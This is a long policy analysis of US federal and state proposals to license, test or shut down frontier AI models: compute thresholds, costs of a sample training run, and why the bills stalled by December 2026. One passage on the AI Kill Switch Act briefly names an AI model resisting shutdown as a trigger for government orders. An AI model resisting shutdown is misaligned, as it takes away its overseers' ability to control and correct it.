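A provider would first have to find out about the order. The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, and has to serve orders only on the developer. The provider might therefore hear nothing for the first 45 days, when speed matters most, unless the department chose to tell it. The department would have good reason to, but it might not know which provider to call, because the developer's registration does not include where its models run. Requiring developers to list their main computing suppliers when they register would fix this and add only one line to the form.

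An order works less well against a model that anyone can download. It would apply to modified versions as well as the original, but it would bind only people working with the developer. A stranger who had copied the weights before the order could keep using them.

### Three weeks with the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed making the testing in Trump's order compulsory. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061), part of a package he released on July 21, would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, says the developer would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it.

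Warner's bill covers a model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit," high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the tests and update them. This approach keeps up as algorithms improve, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until late in training. With a compute threshold, it would know before it started. Developers would also have to enter a covered model in a public registry run by NIST before releasing it.

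The NSA could not block a release. Its director would share guidance on any security threats, but the developer would not have to follow it. The bill does not require the developer to wait for the tests to finish before release, or specify what happens if the agency needs more than 21 days. It is similar to S. 2938, which has no time limit.

A developer that failed to give access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance. The attorney general would first have to send a notice and allow seven days to comply. By King & Spalding's description, a company could release its model untested, wait for the notice, and then hand the model over without paying a fine, by which time the public might have had it for weeks. Warner could prevent this by starting the fine on the day of release.

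Warner's package also contains a bill on data centers, S. 5054. Sites that need 25 megawatts or more would have to disclose their water and electricity use, backup power and similar details, which the government would publish. New AI data centers would lose a tax break unless they met a green-building standard. The bill has no rule about customers or training runs, so officials could learn a site's monthly power use from it but not whether the site had trained a frontier model.

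### A Senate compromise and a kill switch

In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to negotiate a bipartisan Senate bill. Stan, citing Reuters, described a plan that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The plan is similar to S. 5616 in that a developer could release its model unless the government objected.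 The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and neither report mentions any duty for compute suppliers. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) over the summer. Conner groups it with the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to address the problem of restricting dangerous models, but he does not describe its terms. "Kill switch" can mean either a power for officials to order a shutdown or a duty on developers to build systems that can be shut down. The duty is harder to meet once a model has been copied to many data centers, and meeting it could require help from the companies that run them. Crowell & Moring's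 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (November 18, 2026) listed mandatory kill switches among the ideas with growing support in both parties.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a December floor vote on a single bill combining his package. Crowell & Moring instead listed frontier-model safety among the priorities of the Congress that meets in January. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also described new AI safeguards as work for the incoming Democratic majorities. Obernolte, Trahan, Warner and Lieu would all have to reintroduce their bills.

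## One training run under each proposal

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model on 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, then sells access to it in the United States. The company is big enough for the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, and the model is among the most capable of its time. If each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second and achieves 35 percent of that, the total is

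120,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

The count would pass 10^24 in the first seven hours, 10^25 on the third day and 10^26 on the 28th. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, renting the chips would cost about $8.6 million a day and $520 million in all. Under most of the proposals, the company could start this run without getting permission.

### Checking the speed of the chip

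NVIDIA advertises the H100 as reaching "one petaflop", or 10^15 operations per second, on 32-bit calculations. NVIDIA's datasheet for the chip lists 1,979 trillion for 16-bit calculations, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the figure is half that, about 990 trillion, so 10^15 is a fair round number.

The datasheet also lists a slower H100, a card that fits an ordinary server slot and reaches about 757 trillion operations per second on the same basis. A cluster of 120,000 of the faster chips peaks at 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, above the 10^20 threshold in President Biden's order and in S. 5616, the Romney bill. The same number of slower cards peaks at 9.1 × 10^19, below the threshold, but would still exceed 10^26 operations within the 60 days.

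The U.S. Senate text of S. 5616 does not specify the precision of the "integer or floating-point operations" it counts, so the threshold for a covered data center is unclear. An H100 reaches almost 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers with sparsity, and about 25,000 of them would make a covered data center. On 16-bit numbers without sparsity, it would take about 101,000. An owner of 50,000 H100s could not tell from the text whether it had to report. The new office could have settled this in its reporting procedures.

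### Who would know, who would approve and who could stop it

The table shows how each proposal would apply if it were in force and the company had rented its chips from an American cloud provider. The last column shows what would change if the company used its own data center.

| Proposal | Who learns of the run | Approval needed | Who could stop training | Penalty | In the company's own data center |
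|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's blueprint (2023) | Regulator, before training; the provider might also report it | License for the company; separate one for the provider | Regulator, through the license | None given | Company also needs the data-center license |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Oversight body, through license conditions | License for the company, at an unstated time | No one named | None given | No change |
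| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed reporting rule (2023–24) | Commerce, from the company (run) and the provider (cluster) | None | No one | Those of the Defense Production Act | Company files both reports |
| Center for AI Policy's model law (2024) | New agency, from permit applications and chip forms | Permits for training, weights and deployment; hardware permit for the provider | Agency or president | 10 to 25 years for training after a refusal | Company also needs the hardware permit |
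| Romney–Reed framework (2024) | Oversight body, before training; provider reports a large user | License before release | No one named | Left to a later bill | Chip seller reports the purchase |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Commerce, from the company (tests, security) and the site's owner (location) | None, but Commerce may prohibit release | No one directly | Up to $1 million a day; 10 years for releasing a prohibited model | Company reports the site |
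| Center for AI Policy's 2025 version | New agency, before release | Deployment permit after a private audit | Government, in an emergency | None announced | Company must meet data-center standards |
| S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department, before release | None, but the company must take part in tests | No one | At least $1 million a day | No change |
| S. 4214, the data-center freeze (2026) | No one | None, if the site already exists | No one | None set | Company cannot build or upgrade the site |
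| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No one, unless the company volunteers | None | No one under the order | None | No change |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Outside assessors, who check a safety plan | None | No one | Up to $1 million a day | No change |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Commerce knows of the company, not the run | None | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Up to $10 million a day and 10 years for defying an order | No provider to cut off the chips |
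| Secure AI Development Act (2026) | NSA, 21 days before sale | None | No one | At least $100,000 a day, after a warning | No change |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Homeland Security, after an incident | None | No one | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | No change |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Department of AI, before training | Training illegal during the pause; then a charter, a plan and approval to deploy | Department of AI | Up to 20 years for recklessness; dissolution | No change |

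The company would have to wait for an official's decision before starting the run only under Microsoft's blueprint, the 2024 model law, the superintelligence bill and possibly the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an online post on the June 2026 draft, calls the draft a "visibility" bill and not a "control" bill, because a developer that does badly in its audit can still release its model. The post welcomed the draft anyway, since the government had no visibility at all. Most of the proposals in the table also provide visibility and not control.

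The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government more control, but only over models in use, so the company's 60-day training run would go ahead. The act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing at current prices. These companies would have to be able to shut their models down, and Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, for example if a model resisted a shutdown or caused ten deaths.

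### What a delay would cost

Delay would cost the company more than most of the fines. If it had its chips ready before applying under the model law, a 60-day review could cost another $520 million in rent, as much as the run itself. A startup that had raised money for this one run might have no other work for the chips during the review.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days before a court reviewed the evidence, during which the company would pay about $390 million in chip rent. The $10 million daily fine for ignoring the order is only slightly more than the company's daily rent, so the prison term would probably matter more to executives deciding whether to obey.

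S. 5616 would strain the budget less. Its 90-day review comes after training, so the company could use the chips for other work but would lose three months of sales. A company that ignored the bill's testing standards for all 60 days of training would owe at most $60 million, or 12 percent of its rent. S. 2938 would start fining a company only when it released a model without taking part in the tests. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is about an eighth of the run's daily cost, but the fine's size relative to the model's revenue would matter more.

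### When the company owns the data center

A company with its own data center has no outside supplier to report on it. For an American company, though, moving from rented chips to its own makes little difference under the federal texts. The customer checks in S. 5616 and in Commerce's cloud rule apply to foreigners, so the provider in this example would not have reported the run anyway. The cluster's owner must report the cluster in both cases. Under S. 5616 that report contains a name and a location, so it would not show whether the site had trained any frontier models.

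The gap is much wider under proposals that rely on suppliers for information. Under Microsoft's blueprint, a company with its own licensed site would have to report its own large training runs. The Romney–Reed framework would partly close the gap because hardware sellers would also report large buyers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Commerce to add a registry of large concentrations of computing hardware to its 2024 reporting rule. Its comment, Chaudhry (2024), *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for: Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, also recommended a confidential channel for workers at the companies the rule covered. The model law's chip forms would have tracked these concentrations from the day they took effect, but as sales forms they would have missed chips that companies already owned, and the largest companies owned a great many in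 2024.

Workers may be the better source of information inside a company's own building. Mowshowitz strongly supported the model law's whistleblower protections. The June 2026 draft also had them, and *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* notes that they covered the entire industry, while the draft's other safety duties covered only the largest developers.

An order to stop is also harder to enforce when a company owns its chips. Commerce could enlist a cloud provider to stop a run on rented chips, but only the company can switch off chips in its own data center. The FRONTIER Act has no step for checking that the company has complied, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security verify compliance with its orders.

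Buying chips could also move a company into a stricter tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the FRONTIER Act counts AI development spending however a company's accountants treat it, and that the higher duties begin on the day a company crosses the line, not at the end of its fiscal year. Renting chips for the 60 days would cost a new company about $520 million, below the $1 billion needed for the middle tier. Buying 120,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each would cost $3 billion. If those purchases count, as the post suggests by mentioning capitalized spending, the company would cross the $1 billion line before it trained anything, though it would still need more than $50 million in revenue to owe the extra duties.

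### A run of 3 × 10^25 operations

A smaller company might use 16,500 of the same chips for 60 days, performing 3 × 10^25 operations at a rental cost of about $71 million. The cluster would peak at 1.65 × 10^19 operations per second, far below the reporting threshold. Most of the proposals in the table would not apply to this run. The two 2024 Commerce thresholds, the Romney–Reed framework, S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act all start at 10^26 operations. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version would also exempt the company, unless it spent $1 billion on training elsewhere.

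This run would be close to the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. Homeland Security would set the price used in that test, and the run would cross the threshold at about $4.20 per chip-hour.

Under the superintelligence bill, by contrast, the same run would be illegal throughout the pause, starting the day after the law passed. The model law would have required a training plan and two monthly tests, and permits if the model turned out to be near the frontier or dangerous. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework has no threshold, so the developer of a general-purpose model of this size would presumably need a license. Senator Warner's bill and Executive Order 14409 apply based on what a model can do, so either could cover a small model that was good at hacking.

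S. 4214 ignores training compute, but 16,500 chips would draw just enough power to bring a new building for them under its freeze.

### What the thresholds catch

By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but almost none above 10^26. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Extending the trend, Epoch projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts only notable, publicly documented models, so the true totals are likely to be higher, particularly once the largest training runs far exceed a threshold.

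These are counts of models, and one company can release several a year. Commerce's estimate of zero to 15 companies in 2024 could therefore hold for some time even as the number of models rises. An office that reviews companies would have a manageable workload under a threshold of 10^26. An office that reviews every release, like the one in S. 5616, would have to grow roughly as fast as Epoch's curve or let many models pass unexamined, which the bill allows.

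The estimates also show that outsiders can't tell precisely how much computing a training run used. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that spans the 10^26 threshold, and labels its best guess of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative. Its range for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Anthropic knows the actual figures, and a cloud provider could estimate them closely from billing records. A regulator without information from either would have to guess whether the law applied, so a compute threshold needs to come with a reporting requirement or access to records.

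### Cheaper training and the case against a fixed number

The faster training gets cheaper, the sooner a fixed threshold goes out of date. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in an older report that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, which do not change the number of operations. If better algorithms alone cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, a company could match the example model with fewer than 10^26 operations after nine months and fewer than 10^25 within three years.

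Each year the threshold covers more models because developers spend more, but it covers a smaller share of the models that are as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. Raising the threshold reduces the workload but shrinks that share further, yet it is the only change the FRONTIER Act allows its under secretary to make. The model law would have let the agency's administrator change its technical thresholds expressly to keep up with better algorithms.

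Computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* argued more broadly that thresholds are likely to fail at reducing risk because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* collects similar objections to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Better data and designs can make a model more capable without more computing, and some harms, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, occur with models of every size. A developer may also put its effort into staying under the threshold instead of making its model safer.

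The objection about misinformation is weak against S. 5616, which deals only with weapons and cyberattacks. The incentive to keep training runs below the threshold is a stronger objection, and it grows with the burden of the requirements above it. A company would have little reason to shrink a $520 million training run to avoid sending a quarterly email, but much more reason if it faced a 60-day wait for a permit that officials might refuse.

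Supporters of thresholds propose a more limited role for them than the critics assume. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe the threshold as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They do not think it should determine what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article published after the veto of California's S.B. 1047, calls thresholds imperfect but among the best available options for identifying models that may be high-risk and triggering further scrutiny.

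JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) addresses the same question of which models call for regulation and lists other ways to sort them, including benchmark scores and revenue. Benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test, and a developer that wants a low score can usually get one. Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue test would miss a research company with no customers, which is the gap Daniel King found in the FRONTIER Act.

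The filter argument defends a compute threshold only if the bill uses it to select models for further testing. S. 5616 and the model law both do this. Under S. 5616, the threshold determines who must submit test results, and the results determine whether the model may go on sale. Under the model law, crossing the threshold starts monthly tests. In the superintelligence bill's pause, however, the threshold alone determines whether training is a crime, so it would be a crime to train even a harmless model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The objections to thresholds apply in full to the pause, at least until a secretary can adjust the number.

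### Computing after the first training run, and computing abroad

Developers now improve models substantially after the initial run by training them further and by letting them use more computing on each answer. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning by the same developer toward its total, but the model law counted only the "final training run," a phrase that fits the methods of 2024 better than those of 2026. No training threshold counts the computing a model uses to answer questions, so two models with the same training total can have very different capabilities.

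S. 5616 defines a developer to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. Read literally, this definition would make a small firm a covered developer if it spent a few hundred dollars adapting the example model to its own paperwork. The firm would then have testing and cybersecurity duties designed for the company that spent $520 million.

Location matters most for the rules on training. If the same run took place in another country on a foreign company's chips, enforcing a US training permit would require that country's help. The rules on release are easier to enforce abroad, because losing the American market is a serious threat to a company that sells access through its own servers. S. 5616 covers any model above the threshold that users in the United States can reach, wherever its developer trained it.

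A federal license requirement would not threaten a developer abroad that gives its weights away. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the frontier by about four months. A developer that used every review and appeal under S. 5616 could wait more than twice that long. By then, Americans might be able to download a model as capable as the one the government was still reviewing.

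## Why none became law

No proposal for a federal AI license is known to have reached a committee vote by early December 2026, with the 119th Congress due to end on January 3. There are several plausible reasons: AI companies changed their minds about licensing, industry lobbied against strict rules, politicians feared falling behind China, President Trump opposed mandates, committees competed to write the law, and Congress could not agree on what to do about state laws. But bills without a license requirement also stalled, so the requirement cannot be the only reason. In the same weeks, Congress passed a law on data-center electricity and prepared to add new limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill.

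### How far each proposal got

| Furthest stage by early December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Outline without bill text | Blumenthal–Hawley framework; Rep. Jayapal's National AI Charter Act |
| Full text, no known sponsor | Center for AI Policy's model laws of 2024 and 2025 |
| Talks stalled before a bill appeared | Senate negotiators' plan of September 2026 |
| Introduced, then lapsed with its Congress | S. 5616, which followed the Romney–Reed framework |
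| Introduced, no committee vote known | S. 2938; S. 4214; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Secure AI Development Act |

Congress never voted down a license, because most sponsors dropped the idea before they introduced a bill. Hawley and Blumenthal took two years to turn their framework into a bill and left the license out. Romney's group took eight months to produce a bill and replaced its license with a power to prohibit a release. That bill, S. 5616, had 15 days, over Christmas, before it lapsed and Romney left the Senate. The superintelligence bill was the only introduced bill in the table that would have required developers to hold a license, and Sanders introduced it six weeks before the midterm elections.

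The bills also had few supporters. Three senators had sponsored or cosponsored S. 2938, and only Sanders had sponsored S. 4214. The FRONTIER Act had more support, with 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but it remained in the House.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, made the newest licensing proposal on October 1. Under her plan, Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Charters would need reapproval every 10 years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Congress, which has been unable to agree on general safety rules, would have to vote on each large company separately, giving that company's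 rivals and critics many chances to block its charter.

Jayapal would also let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon, whose headquarters are in her district, rents out computing power and develops its own models, so it would presumably have to give up one. A split would remove the conflict of interest that Heim and colleagues worried about, in which a supplier has to check itself. But the framework does not define "AI company," so it is unclear which firms would have to split.

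### The companies' change of position

OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for licensing in 2023. By May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the Senate to avoid rules that would slow companies like his. Senators who favored a license could no longer argue that the companies they would regulate wanted one.

Later changes in industry support and party control can only partly explain why licensing failed. Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft had just endorsed licensing and Democrats held the White House and the Senate. Neither senator introduced a bill to carry out the framework in the almost 16 months left in that Congress. A bill might have failed anyway in the House, which had a Republican majority.

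The companies also dropped their opposition to binding rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts, the bill would also override some state laws and make Commerce the only federal agency that could suspend a model, with a judge's approval.

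By late 2026, Anthropic was proposing that Congress impose duties on developers in return for fewer state rules and strict limits on the government's power to intervene. Under a licensing law, by contrast, a company would have to wait for permission and would get little in exchange, except perhaps protection from competitors who could not get a license.

### What lobbying can explain

The best-documented lobbying campaign of the period was about chips. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in 2025 Nvidia led an effort, backed by the White House, that kept the measure out of the annual defense bill. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the bill's champion, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen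 Huang, that the company had spent $5 million (Banks's own figure) and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

No similar campaign against the federal licensing proposals is documented, and one was probably not needed to stop them. A company has little reason to spend $5 million opposing a bill that three of 100 senators support.

Lobbying had clearer effects in the states. CSIS reports that California's S.B. 1047 met significant industry pushback before the governor vetoed it. New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from their own frontier AI bill after fierce opposition. But companies did not always succeed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a March 2026 hearing and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it.

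Safety groups also spent money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports stronger AI rules, ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to give up state AI laws. The industry's spending on the 2026 elections did not produce a friendlier Congress. Companies have been much better at stopping rules than at winning the single national standard they want, so each side has usually been able to block the other.

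### Trump and the race with China

After January 2025, any AI law needed either the support of President Trump, who saw regulation as a handicap, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. In November he told the public that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want," The Standard reported. The investment bank ING thought sweeping federal limits on data-center construction were unlikely while he was in office, because his administration considered data centers essential to competing with China.

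The Trump administration briefly considered something close to a license. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which future models with major security implications would be released "after they've been proven safe." Taken literally, that would be a deployment license. CSIS treats the episode as a sign that the administration's dislike of regulation has limits, but the order Trump signed in June made the testing voluntary.

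On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce those promises. Senate talks on a binding law were stalling at the time. The accord gave senators who disliked the bill an alternative to cite, but it probably did not cause the stall, since the talks had begun earlier and involved separate disagreements.

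Trump's opposition cannot explain the failures before he returned to office. President Biden supported reporting rules and customer checks, and no licensing bill reached him. The China argument is a serious objection to Sanders's pause, which would stop American companies outright. But S. 2938 also failed to advance, and the argument is weak against that bill because a cooperative developer could always release its model.

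### Committees and their territory

AI involves commerce, defense, energy, science and the courts, which different committees handle. That division helped persuade Obernolte and Trahan to split up their June 2026 draft, and it meant that Hawley did not sit on the committee handling S. 2938.

A new committee could bring the work on AI together in one place, but it would take power from the existing ones. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to become House speaker in January, would not rule out a select panel on AI, and Semafor reported the next month that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it, according to Lau and colleagues. The Senate had the same argument. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's AI work. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Chris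 Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint House and Senate panel to develop broader proposals while the standing committees worked on near-term bills. On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader. Schumer had not taken a position on a new panel.

Committee rivalry explains the bills' delay better than their defeat. The electricity bill also fell under more than one committee, and the chairs and senior Democrats of the Senate's energy and environment committees solved that problem by writing it together. No frontier AI bill had sponsors with that much control over the calendar until September 2026, when Commerce chairman Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune joined the Senate talks. Those talks stalled for other reasons.

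### The fight over state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, was the most visible obstacle to AI legislation. Republicans in Congress put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

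The administration tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

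Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered a compromise that combined federal safety rules for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes.

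Safety groups criticized the compromise the day it came out. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum states had already set into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to justify displacing state laws. Within ten days, groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

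The industry argues that a company operating nationwide should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumption about adoption.

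The dispute over preemption does not follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel on December 1, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that the goal was a consistent national approach, not preemption in itself. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

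In July the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. A floor would meet Carson's objection but remove what companies most wanted from a federal law.

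The fight over preempting state law was a major reason the lighter federal bills stalled. It mattered much less for the licensing proposals, because none got far enough for its effect on state law to become an issue.

### Heavier and lighter bills in the states

State legislatures considered both heavier and lighter rules for frontier developers, but only the lighter ones became law. California's S.B. 1047, the most demanding bill that any legislature passed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. These checks would have applied to Americans, unlike those in S. 5616.

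| State measure | Outcome | License? | Duties on compute suppliers? | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 | Passed; vetoed September 2024 | No | Yes, including customer checks | Required |
| California S.B. 53 | Signed September 2025 | No | No | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | No | No | Optional, as in California |
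| Illinois S.B. 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | No | None reported | Required |

New York's law comes closest to a license by requiring developers to register with the state. They had to start registering in November 2026, before the law takes effect on January 1, WXXI News reported in October.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote S.B. 1047, also wrote S.B. 53, which dropped the first bill's duties on compute suppliers, including customer checks. It also dropped the power to shut a model down completely, which CSIS describes as one of S.B. 1047's most controversial provisions. The record does not show that the customer checks led to the veto of S.B. 1047. Wiener may have thought them reasonable but not worth the risk of another veto.

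States have sometimes retreated from regulating AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill the same year, although it would have required developers only to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to reintroduce it.

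CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and that moderate ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. That pattern suggests a license would also have struggled in the states, but it does not hold in Congress, where the moderate bills failed too. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures, and their legislators did not first have to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. A federal sponsor has to settle that question and also win 60 senators and the president's signature.

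### What Congress accepted on electricity and chips

Congress can move quickly on AI infrastructure. In September 2026, four senators, two from each party, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (H.R. 2347). It would speed up federal permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, and direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy.

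After the elections, the investment firm TD Cowen lowered its estimate of the BAAJA bill's chances from 40 percent to 25 percent. The Senate passed the bill on November 19 by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favor (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Hawley was one of two Republicans who voted no. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). Trump signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

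The law does almost the reverse of what Sanders proposed in S. 4214. It makes data centers more expensive to run but easier to build, and it places no conditions on the models inside them. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had called it "highly ironic" for Congress to answer an election shaped by opposition to data centers by making them easier to build. The bill passed because it gave developers faster power, Democrats protection for household bills, and Trump more construction. Developers would get no comparable benefit from a license unless Congress paired it with preemption, and the proposal would then lose the safety groups' support.

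Limits on chips for foreign buyers also advanced. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. As introduced, it would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licenses for chip exports to China. By December it had become a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The bill is also meant to stop Chinese AI firms from using such chips remotely in data centers elsewhere.

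On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cleared the measure and two others for the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad, a narrower version of the chip registry in the Center for AI Policy's model law. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so all three have a good chance of becoming law.

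Since November 19, the Commerce Department has required a license for certain chip shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Kasanmascheff, an operator may also need a license to start serving such a company with covered chips already on its site. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to covered equipment where its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

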